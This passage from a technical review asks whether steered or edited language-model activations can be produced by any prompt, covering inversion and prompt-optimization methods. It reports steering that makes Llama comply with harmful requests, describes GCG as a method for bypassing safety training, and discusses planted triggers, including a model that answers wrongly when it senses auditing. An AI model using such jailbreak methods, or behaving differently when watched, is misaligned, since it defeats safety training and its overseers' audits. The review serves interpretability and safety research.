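Adding one millionth to every activation at some layer of a language model would almost certainly leave the output the same, and no one would say that the model had entered a strange new condition. But Mishra and colleagues' proof does not depend on the size of the added vector, so the theorems still apply and no prompt produces the edited state.

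Ordinary computing noise has the same effect. Mishra and colleagues found that activations vary slightly with the other inputs in the same batch, so they had to accept near matches. If an exact match were required, a prompt might not even count as a preimage of the activations it produced in another batch.

The lack of an exact matching prompt therefore can't separate meaningful edits from meaningless ones. Text can't exactly produce the activations that result from applying a vector that cleanly removes a model's recognition of being tested, a vector of random noise, or a shift of one millionth, which is too small to matter. Embeddings can produce all three. If an edit were uninterpretable because no prompt produces it, the shift of one millionth would be uninterpretable too.

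Mishra and colleagues argue that steering a model into complying with harmful requests is no evidence that a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. Their theorem supports only the narrower claim that no prompt produces the same activations. Their experiments show that the two claims differ greatly. On 572 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied 3.8% of the time with no attack, 99.0% when steered, and 92.8% when its answer was forced to begin with "Here". On a version trained to resist manipulation of its activations, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time. Their conclusion holds up for the second version because of the experiment rather than the theorem, which applies equally to both.

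### Rounding and near misses

Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorems strictly describe an idealized network. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, which take up 65,536 bits in a common 16-bit format. Specifying one token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so specifying a 4,000-token prompt takes about 68,000. The last token's activations at a layer can't hold that many bits, so some prompts of that length must share the same activations there, and injectivity at the last token fails.

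For the full state, however, each further token adds 17 bits of choice but 65,536 bits of storage, so prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of the full states that the computer can store. Rounding makes the number of storable states finite, so the proof only has to compare it with the number of possible prompts of the same length.

Tests on actual models have found few collisions, where different prompts produce the same activation. Von Strauss rounded last-token activations from large sets of prompts and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, which changes the function but still lets activations take finely graded values. They found no collisions even with 4-bit weights, and the closest activations in the final layer were farther apart than at full precision. Mishra and colleagues did not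 include rounding in their theorems, but they also found no prompts that matched steered states in a 4-bit Llama model.

Rounding makes some edits reachable. If an edit is smaller than half the spacing between storable values, the computer rounds it away, so the original prompt still produces the resulting activation. Because the spacing is usually tiny, this eliminates only the most trivial examples of unreachable states.

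A tolerance ε has the same effect on a larger scale, because the original prompt's activation is already within ε of the edited one whenever the edit is no longer than ε. For longer edits, a different prompt would have to come that close, and counting only partly determines whether one exists.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses such a count to bound what a model can output. Suppose a model's embeddings have d numbers each and lie within a radius r, and the model can't distinguish inputs closer than ε. Then it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs made of m vectors. A model can't have more outputs than distinguishable inputs, so for a given m there are long texts that no choice of m vectors will produce. The length of text a model can be made to write grows at most in proportion to m. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem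 assumes unlimited precision, so it doesn't carry over to long outputs on a real machine.

A similar count limits how much of activation space prompts can come close to. If N prompts give N states in a d-dimensional ball of radius r, the points within ε of at least one state fill at most a fraction N(ε/r)^d of the ball. In Llama, the last token's activation has 4,096 dimensions and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. If ε is a tenth of r, prompts shorter than about 800 tokens are too few to come within ε of every possible last-token activation. The count doesn't rule this out for longer prompts. For the full state, the count rules it out at any prompt length, because each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 128,000 and the number of ε-sized regions to cover by 10^4,096.

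These fractions describe typical points in the ball, and edited states are not typical. An experimenter starts from a natural state and often moves it in a direction the model uses, so the result may lie much closer to some prompt's state than a random point does. None of the theorems here covers that case, which matters most for interpreting an edit as a hypothetical situation.

### How hard it is to decide

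Where no theorem settles a case, one might hope for a program that can determine from the network and the edited state whether a preimage exists. The computational complexity of this problem is known for ReLU networks. The standard version is to decide whether some input satisfies one set of linear constraints while the network's output satisfies another. An edited state fits this format by requiring each activation to equal its edited value or lie within a tolerance of it.

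*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether a matching input exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, each of which is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. Once we guess which units are on, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming quickly finds a suitable input or shows that this guess allows none. But n units allow 2^n guesses. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one layer and a single output.

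Determining whether preimages are unique is also hard for ReLU networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether two given inputs produce the same output, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such pair exists.

These are all worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier to analyze. A single run of the network can confirm a preimage, but proving that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of on-off patterns. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that an activation is unreachable.

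The general problem is harder for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies whether a transformer that reads a whole text at once accepts at least one text. If text length is unlimited, this is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly for every such network. It remains undecidable if the precision of the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the length. Limiting the length or fixing the precision makes the problem decidable but still difficult. Actual language models have both limits, so in principle one could try every prompt, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of 1,000-token prompts has more than 5,000 digits.

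The search becomes manageable when the target includes the activations at every token position. In a decoder-only model, the activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so one can find the tokens one at a time, in order. Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm works this way and needs at most 128 million trials for 1,000 tokens. If no token fits at some position, no prompt of that length produces the target.

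## Recovering an input from a whole internal state

One way to find out whether an ordinary input can produce an edited state is to try to recover such an input from the state itself, a process known as inversion. The usual method treats it as a minimization problem. Given a target state s′, we look for the input x that makes

‖f(x) − s′‖² + wR(x)

as small as possible. The first term measures how far the state of x is from the target. R(x) is a penalty that grows as x looks less like an ordinary input, and w sets how much the penalty counts.

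### Matching a state by gradient descent

Similar methods for small networks go back to the 1980s. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to a deep network that had learned to classify 1.2 million images. Their search starts from random noise. At each step, it runs the image through the network, measures the distance to the target, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect that distance. It then adjusts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the sum of the distance and the penalty, and repeats this hundreds of times while the network's weights stay fixed. One part of the penalty keeps pixel values in a normal range, and the other favours smooth images by discouraging large differences between neighbouring pixels.

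Mahendran and Vedaldi divided each error by the average distance between the states of two different photographs, because the size of an error is meaningful only relative to how spread out the network's states are. Over 100 test photographs, the error rarely exceeded 20% at any of the 20 layers, and it averaged 8.5% at the last layer. Every target state came from a real photograph, so some input produced it exactly, and the error came entirely from the search and the penalty. An error of 10% for an edited state would therefore not be evidence that no input can produce it.

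The smoothness penalty makes the match worse, especially in early layers. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made it a hundred times heavier, the error at the first layer rose from 10% to 41%. Choosing the penalty's weight, w, is a bit like choosing the set of inputs in the definition of reachability. The search may end at almost any image when w is small, but a large w keeps it among smooth images, so it may never reach the only image that matches.

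### Inputs that match but look like noise

When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty much weaker, the states still matched closely, but the images barely resembled natural ones. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this effect systematically in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that gives nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a particular natural image or sound. In human vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather and colleagues started from white noise and used no penalty in their main experiments.

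They counted a search as successful only if the two states matched far better than random pairs of training examples did, on three measures, and the network put the metamer in the same class as the original. In networks with residual connections, they matched activations only at stages where all the branches come back together, which amounts to matching the full state.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks in the main tests, human recognition fell as the matched stage got deeper, to close to chance at the last stages. The networks recognized the metamers as well as the original photographs, but many metamers looked like noise to people. The same thing happened with two speech networks, where people picked a word from 793 options. A smoothness penalty made the images easier to recognize, though still much harder than natural ones.

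If someone inverts the CoinRun edit that removes the coin and keeps the end wall, and finds an image that produces the edited state, that image may well look like static. The agent will never see static in a game, and the image doesn't show what the edit means. But a game frame could still produce the same state, since every metamer in Feather and colleagues' experiments shares its state with an ordinary photograph, to within the accuracy of the match. Looking for a game frame would require restricting the search to pictures the game can draw, for example by varying where the coin, walls and obstacles are.

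### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Text can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues for decoder-only models, avoids this problem by finding the tokens in order.

A toy model has three tokens, a, b and c, with values 1, 2 and 3. The state at each position is the token's value plus 0.3 times the previous state, so the prompt "b a c" produces the states 2, 1.6 and 3.48. SIPIT receives these three numbers and works as follows.

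1. At the first position, a would give 1, b would give 2 and c would give 3. The target is 2, so the first token is b.
2. After b, the next token would give 1.6 if it were a, 2.6 if it were b and 3.6 if it were c. The target is 1.6, so the second token is a.
3. After "b a", the candidates give 1.48, 2.48 and 3.48. The target is 3.48, so the third token is c.

This takes at most 3 × 3 = 9 trials, while there are 27 possible three-token prompts. For N tokens and a vocabulary of V, SIPIT needs at most N × V trials, while there are V^N possible prompts. Injectivity guarantees, with probability one, that only one token fits at each step.

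SIPIT needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. With only the last number, 3.48, one would have to try whole prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in each state is less than half the smallest gap between two candidates' states. In the toy model that gap is always 1, so SIPIT tolerates any error below 0.5.

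Nikolaou and colleagues tested both uniqueness and recovery. They compared 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token state. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again finding no collisions. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so most of the support for uniqueness comes from the theorem.

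The recovery test used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings. SIPIT, which uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first, recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took about 3,900 seconds. HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to find approximate prompts, took about 6,100 seconds and recovered none of the prompts. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without an error and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

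Longer texts may be harder to recover. Von Strauss measured the distance between two prompts' states relative to the difference between the prompts. For the hardest pairs, this ratio shrank as the texts grew longer and as activations were rounded more coarsely, so recovering those prompts would need more precise states.

### How often a search misses an input that exists

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) attempted the same task with a different search. At each position, their algorithm adjusts an embedding vector, which need not belong to any token, until the state it produces is close to the target. It then looks up the nearest real tokens, runs them through the model one by one, and accepts the first that reproduces the state. If none does, it takes the nearest token and moves to the next position.

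They tested the method on the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small, using ten-token passages of web text. With up to 1,000 steps per position and 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of 450 passages exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 passages. On a shared set of 100 passages, it recovered 73% with the first setting and 96% with the second, while SIPIT recovered 100% and was 27 to 47 times faster.

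Every passage in this experiment had a preimage, so whenever a search failed, it had missed an input that existed. About one search in three failed at the setting that used less compute.

The failures were mostly on very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings are crowded together and point in almost the same direction, so a tiny error in the adjusted vector is enough to select the wrong token. Sometimes the vector matched the internal state well and still led to the wrong token. A close match from a vector that need not be a token's embedding is therefore weak evidence that any text can produce the state. It is weaker still for edited states, because Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem implies that suitable embedding vectors can reproduce an edited layer whether or not any text can.

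One can tell whether the recovery worked, without knowing the original text, by running the chosen tokens through the model. The total error was around 10^−11 for passages that the search had recovered exactly, and about ten orders of magnitude larger for passages with at least one wrong token.

A search can also get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the match worse although a better match exists elsewhere. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, ran into this with Llama-3-8B. Their first method adjusted, at every position, a weight for each of the model's more than 120,000 tokens, but at deeper layers it stalled and returned unreadable text. They then split the search into two phases, first finding suitable embeddings and then the tokens nearest to them. For deep layers, they also restricted the embeddings to combinations of a set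 of base vectors, which left fewer numbers to adjust. This version recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that no prompt could be found.

Dong and colleagues also had a problem with text similar to the noisy images. At shallow layers, the optimized embeddings grew larger than those of any real tokens, which led to wrong tokens in the second phase. The researchers added a penalty that kept the embeddings statistically similar to real ones.

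### Looking for a prompt behind a steered state

Mishra and colleagues tested SIPIT on states edited with two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona. They used ten prompts per vector on three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). As a control, they first ran SIPIT on the natural states, and it recovered the original prompts in all three models. On the steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Even the best candidate token produced a state far from the steered one, whereas the correct token had produced a state very close to the natural one.

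Suppose an experimenter steers "b a c" in the toy model by adding 0.2 at each position, so that the states become 2.2, 1.86 and 3.758. At the first position the tokens can give only 1, 2 or 3, so none matches 2.2 and SIPIT stops. If we instead take the nearest token at each position, we get the original prompt, "b a c".

Mishra and colleagues did the same with the real models. In most cases the nearest tokens matched the original prompt exactly, and in the rest they differed at a few positions. In Llama this held even at high steering strengths. When the researchers ran the reconstructed prompts, the models gave their unsteered responses.

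They interpret this as a sign that steering shifts activations in a way that no other prompt can reproduce. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Let d be the difference between another token's state and the original token's state. The other token's state is closer to the steered state than the original is only if the steering vector's component in the direction of d is longer than half of d. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles, so a steering vector can be quite long without meeting this condition for any token, which leaves the original prompt nearest. More importantly, the original prompt doesn't produce the steered behaviour, so the edited state is too far from it for approximate reachability to tell us much.

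The failure at the first token also rules out only prompts that would match the steered states from the first position. The state there depends on a single token, so trying the whole vocabulary covers every such prompt. A longer prompt might still produce the steered states at later positions, after some prefix. Mishra and colleagues searched for such a prefix by adding worked examples, but these moved Llama's activations farther from the steered ones and the other two models' activations only slightly farther.

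Other searches also failed. When the researchers told the Llama model to copy the steered response, it did so word for word, but its activations at those positions still didn't match the steered ones. They also put 1 to 15 freely adjustable embedding vectors in front of the prompt, but these failed to reproduce the steered text. Continuous inputs can match any edited layer when every position is free to vary, so this last failure may only mean that a short prefix gives too little freedom or that the optimizer got stuck.

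Some of the gap may come from how experimenters usually steer. *Steer Like the LLM* found that popular steering methods don't match what prompts do inside the model, and that varying the strength from token to token brings them closer. Mishra and colleagues added the same vector at every position, so their results may overstate the gap for more careful edits.

### Inverters that learn to write the input

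One can train a second network to turn states back into inputs, which avoids a new search for each state. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) did this for images in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*. Their network recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers of a classifier, and even from its predicted class probabilities.

*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Intervention Lens*, uses a trained inverter to show what an edit means in words. The method computes a single vector for a short biography by averaging the last-layer activations of a text-embedding model. It edits the vector to change the person's gender, and the inverter writes a new biography from the result. The inverter uses two language models. The first drafts a text from the edited vector. The second improves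 the draft over up to 20 rounds, each time using the current draft, the draft's vector, the target vector, and the difference between the two vectors.

One original biography describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer on a list of top lawyers for 2017–2018. After an edit from male to female, the inverter produced a biography of a "Ms. Wax" who was on the same list in 2016 and whose work includes family law and bankruptcy. Across all the biographies of men, human annotators identified the subject as female in 86% of cases after the edit, compared with 10% before. A less expected change was that "Dr." often became "Ms." when the edit turned male doctors into women, which Avitan and colleagues take as evidence that the model's representation of gender contains professional stereotypes.

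Some of these changes come from the inverter. When Avitan and colleagues ran it on unedited vectors, it still altered numbers and places and paraphrased sentences. The texts also became more predictable, with average perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) falling from 22.6 to 18.2 when measured with Mistral-7B. A classifier trained to identify professions from these reconstructions was right 81.5% of the time, against 86.4% for one trained on the originals, so some information about the professions was lost. Avitan and colleagues therefore compared the edited texts with the unedited reconstructions when they counted which words an edit made more or less common. This removes the inverter's average effect, but we still can't tell whether the edit or the inverter gave Ms. Wax her new practice areas.

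A trained inverter also produces text for any vector, including one that no text could produce. It has learned to write plausible biographies, so fluent output is no evidence that the text produces the edited vector. Checking this requires feeding the text back into the original model and measuring how far its vector is from the edited one. The correction loop uses the difference between the two vectors, but it also stops when its budget runs out, however large the difference still is. Most of the paper's evaluation consists of fluency, annotators' judgments and word counts, none of which measures the distance from the edited vector. A reader would want both that distance and the distance for unedited biographies, which shows how close the inverter gets when a matching text certainly exists.

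A newer method uses a similar loop but doesn't test reachability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the pair is scored on how close the reconstruction is to the original. Because a separately trained network does the reconstructing, a good score doesn't mean that the original model would produce the activation if given the description as a prompt. The description may also be poor even when the score is good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chalnev in which such descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev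 concluded that this mostly showed the loop was working.

### What a failed search shows

How much a failed search tells us depends on how often it would have succeeded if an input had existed.

Suppose we think there is an even chance that some prompt produces an edited state, and our search works as well as Słowikowski and Majewski's. At the setting that recovered 97.5% of passages, a failed search lowers the chance from 50% to about 2%. At the setting that recovered 66.9%, it lowers the chance only to about 25%. Their fastest setting recovered just 10% of a set of Wikipedia sentences, and a failure there would leave the chance at 47%. These figures probably overstate how much a failure should lower the chance, because they assume that a prompt behind an edited state is as easy to find as an ordinary sentence. If such prompts exist, they may be strange strings, and a penalty for unnatural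 text would steer the search away from them.

When SIPIT fails to find a match, it rules out every prompt within the chosen tolerance, but only among prompts that line up with the target from the first token. Allowing three extra tokens in front would require trying about 2 × 10^15 prefixes with a vocabulary of 128,000. Searches for longer prompts therefore have to use methods that can miss a match.

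For these methods, the smallest distance found is more informative than a report that the search failed. Mahendran and Vedaldi's percentage error puts that distance on a scale, and running the same search on natural states provides a baseline. If the search usually ends within 10% of the natural states and within 12% of the edited ones, there is little reason to think that no input can produce the edited states. If it ends within 10% of the natural states but never gets within 60% of the edited ones, either no input produces the edited states or the search is much worse at finding the inputs that do.

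## Searching for inputs that produce a chosen feature

Inversion tries to match every number in a state. Researchers more often try the easier task of finding an input that gives one internal quantity a chosen value, leaving the rest of the state free. The quantity can be a neuron (a single activation), a direction (a weighted sum of the activations at a layer, such as their component along a steering vector), or a learned feature, which a second network computes from the activations. If q(s) is the quantity and c the chosen value, the task is to find an input x with q(f(x)) = c. In practice, most researchers don't fix c and instead make q as large as they can.

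An input that produces the chosen value for one activation can still produce a state far from the edited one, because the other activations can take different values. Suppose a layer has two activations and an edit adds 3 to the first, changing the state from (1, 2) to (4, 2). An input that produces (4, −7) matches the first activation exactly, but its state is 9 units from the edited state, while the original state was only 3 units away. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the two states can differ in the other 4,095.

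This can distort a conclusion, as in the case of the agent with three numbers. Patching its coin signal to 0 gave the state (0, 1, 1), which no input produces. But two inputs set the coin signal to 0. One is a frame with neither cue, where the agent goes left, and the other is a frame with only the wall, where it goes right. A search for "coin signal = 0" could return either frame, so the experimenter's answer would depend on which one the search found first.

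### Gradient ascent on pixels

For images, this kind of search is called feature visualization. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) date it to 2009 in *Don't trust your eyes*. It starts from random noise and works much like inverting photographs, except that each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises q. Later versions added penalties that make the images look more natural.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes images optimized to activate a chosen unit as it processes photographs. They used Inception-V1, an image classifier in which each unit of the last layer stands for one known class. If an image optimized for the "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in cats, it should also activate the earlier layers roughly as cat photographs do. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is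 the similarity between photographs of different classes. Over the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored about 0, meaning that the activations from an optimized cat image were no closer to those from a cat photograph than the activations from a pizza photograph would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

These images therefore give the chosen unit a high value through internal states that photographs of the same class do not produce. Part of this difference may arise because feature visualization maximizes the unit's value, usually pushing it far above its values on photographs. Searching for an input that gives the unit a value within its normal range might produce states closer to natural ones.

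Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the optimized image is unrelated to what the unit normally responds to. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy, and its output shuts off one of two routes into a unit. The unit responds to feathers in photographs but to donuts in synthetic images, so feature visualization produces a donut. Someone who used feature visualization to interpret an edit that raises this unit would conclude that the edit simulates a donut. The same method could make the images show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

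A CoinRun agent is unlikely to have been tampered with in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem that applies to ordinary networks. Suppose we know only where a function is largest and smallest, and its values there. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting the function from this information can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the two values. For example, one function on the interval from 0 to 1 might rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another stays near 0 until just before the end and then rises sharply to 1. Both have the same lowest and highest points, but at the midpoint the first is 0.5 and the second is about 0. This matters for edits because most edits set a feature to a moderate value, and knowing which input maximizes the feature doesn't tell us much about which inputs produce moderate values.

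### Swapping tokens

Optimized inputs are useful for studying cues that always occur together. Nearly all the training frames that most strongly activate a coin detector will also show the end wall, but an optimized image needs to contain only what raises the activation. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) give this as one reason to apply the method to language models, where it is difficult because tokens cannot be changed slightly.

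Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), designed in 2023 to get around the safety training of chat models, scores whole-token swaps. It represents each token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Looking up the token's embedding is then a matrix multiplication, so the algorithm can score every possible swap at every position by calculating how q would change if a little of the new token were mixed in. The scores are only estimates, because a real swap replaces the whole token. The algorithm therefore draws a batch of swaps at random from the few hundred with the best scores, runs the model on each resulting prompt, keeps the best one, and repeats.

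The estimates are noisy. When Cardoso and colleagues checked which swaps really raised a feature's activation, they found them spread almost evenly over the top 1,024 scores, although the swaps with the highest scores produced a disproportionate share of the total gain.

GCG usually produces gibberish, and a gibberish prompt is a poor guide to what a feature means or when it would occur. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a term for fluency and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximizes

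L(t) = q(t) − λC(t), where C(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before tᵢ).

C is the prompt's cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts it on average. A value of 3 means that the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 20, and a value of 6 means about 1 in 400. The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for fluency. Suppose prompt A has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 7, and prompt B has 6 and 4. The score is the activation minus λC, so with λ = 0.1, A scores higher, 7.3 to 5.6. With λ = 1, B scores higher, 2 to 1. The two tie at λ = 2/3.

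Nobody knows beforehand which λ suits a feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues ran it with eight prompts of 12 random tokens and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, EPO makes 32 variants of every prompt, each with one token swapped, and then keeps the best of all 256 for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape when no single swap improves the results. After 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds, the user has prompts ranging from plain text that activates the feature weakly to nonsense that activates it strongly.

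One neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model, responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". EPO also produced combinations that would rarely occur in any text, such as "example f.ie.". At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of short passages, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the passages that activated it most in 500 million tokens of text.

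This interpretation of the neuron holds only for activations above 5. Below that, many unrelated prompts also activate it. An edit that sets the neuron to 8 therefore corresponds fairly clearly to a phrase about examples. If an edit sets it to 3, text that produces the same value is easy to find, but that text is of no particular kind.

EPO can also move activations far in meaningless directions. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers. For the typical direction, EPO found prompts that moved activations farther along it than any passage in 100 million tokens of existing text. When the researchers accepted only fairly fluent prompts, searching the existing text did slightly better. So finding an input that moves activations along a steering vector is not evidence that the vector represents anything, since inputs can do the same for a random vector.

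### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compares search methods on 715 tasks. In 205 of them, the target is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Another 500 are story edits, in which the method must rewrite one sentence so that the model expects a different word at the end. These use 100 short stories with five alternative target words each. The last 10 use models with a planted trigger, a phrase or theme that makes the model misbehave, and the method must recover the trigger from the misbehaviour.

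The researchers also built two variants of EPO, because swapping single tokens often gets stuck, for example when an important word consists of two tokens and changing either one alone ruins it. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist has GPT-4o rewrite its current prompts and adds the new versions to the pool. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus a random selection of the others, and has LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, write the rest.

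The table gives average scores for outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The feature scores cover the 102 features from the language model Gemma-2-2B, and a score of 1 equals the feature's strongest activation in a large body of ordinary text. The story scores measure, in logits, how far the edit shifted the model towards the new word. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

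| Method | Features | Story edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 2.11 | no output in the range |
| EPO | 3.11 | 1.80 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 1.65 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | not tested |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 2.41 |

GPT-4o did worst on features, although it had a description of each feature and example texts that activate it. It did best on stories, where it knew the target word and EPO-Assist did not. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%.

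Reasonably fluent text can push a feature to three or four times its strongest value in ordinary text. So if an experimenter sets a single feature to twice its normal maximum, that value is outside the natural range, but some prompt may well produce it. The same prompt may not reproduce the rest of the edited state.

All methods did badly on the planted triggers. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered any password of two or three tokens. A partial password has no effect on the model's behaviour, so the search gets no signal until the whole password is in place. A failed search for such a prompt is therefore even weaker evidence that none exists than most failed inversions are.

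A better target helps EPO a great deal. One of the models gives wrong answers when the prompt suggests that someone is auditing it. EPO never recovered the auditing theme when it targeted the wrong answers themselves. Graham and colleagues then fitted a direction to the model's activations that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. When EPO targeted that direction, its prompts set off the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But fitting the direction required examples of the trigger, just as a clean coin vector would require frames with a coin and no end wall.

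### How searches cheat

A search that maximizes a number can often raise it in ways the researcher did not intend. One ContextBench story begins with a young politician proposing a healthcare plan and ends with economic experts finding it "sound" or "rash". The task was to make "rash" more likely. A person might write that the politician had prepared the plan in a hurry. EPO produced a nearly meaningless sentence that mentions shingles, fever and headache, which makes "rash" likely in its medical sense.

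Simpler tricks are more common. In a random sample of 20 stories, Graham and colleagues found that EPO and GCG each put the target word into the sentence in 8, while EPO-Assist did so in 2. In another story, EPO turned "secure" into "vulnerable" by adding "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system. Thompson and colleagues rejected every prompt containing the target word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it.

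Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, found the same problem when they searched for prompts that target a direction inside the model. The prompts were meant to make models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user's stated opinion. The sycophantic answer in their test was often labeled "(A)", and some of the optimized prompts contained the letter "b", which makes a model more likely to answer "B" whatever the question.

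Some shortcuts are informative about the feature. If a feature responds strongly to the medical sense of "rash", it doesn't stand for haste. In one ContextBench case, EPO's prompts showed that a feature with a misleading published description fires mostly on the number 1. In CoinRun, a search for images that activate the coin detector might return a yellow blob, which would be informative about the detector. But it would be a mistake to treat the blob as the situation that an edit of the coin detector simulates.

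### Fluency as a test of naturalness

A limit on cross-entropy in effect determines which inputs count when testing whether a state is reachable, and where to set it is a matter of judgment. Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token passages from a large text collection had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treat anything below 6 as ordinary. Graham and colleagues accept values up to 9, where the typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,000. They also set a lower limit of 3, because very low values often come from text that repeats the same word. On a subset of their examples, people's fluency ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (a correlation of 0.94).

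Fluency is still a weak test of an input's relevance. The sentence with "however" is fluent but does not describe a house with poor security. The measure also depends on which language model makes the predictions.

Cardoso and colleagues asked whether a fluency penalty makes optimized prompts easier to understand. Their method, ADAPT, builds prompts from single tokens by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves the prompts by swapping tokens, choosing about half of the swaps from gradient scores and half from the model's predictions. It keeps the prompts in three groups that don't compete with each other, which prevents near copies of one prompt from filling the search.

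Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, which only adds likely tokens, on 84.0%. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%, whereas in ContextBench, by Graham and colleagues, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Among other differences between the two comparisons, Graham and colleagues counted only outputs within their fluency range, while Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in the scores and let GCG improve six prompts independently.

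Three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (the pattern is obvious and matches real examples). They rated ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, and heavier penalties lowered the activations. Prompts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). Prompts that activated a feature more than the strongest example in ordinary text did were mostly easy to interpret, even without a fluency penalty. The raters agreed only moderately, and they judged against feature descriptions that the authors had written. Still, the results suggest that a strange-looking prompt can show what a feature responds to. But fluency matters when judging whether such a prompt would ever turn up in use.

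### How the rest of the state differs

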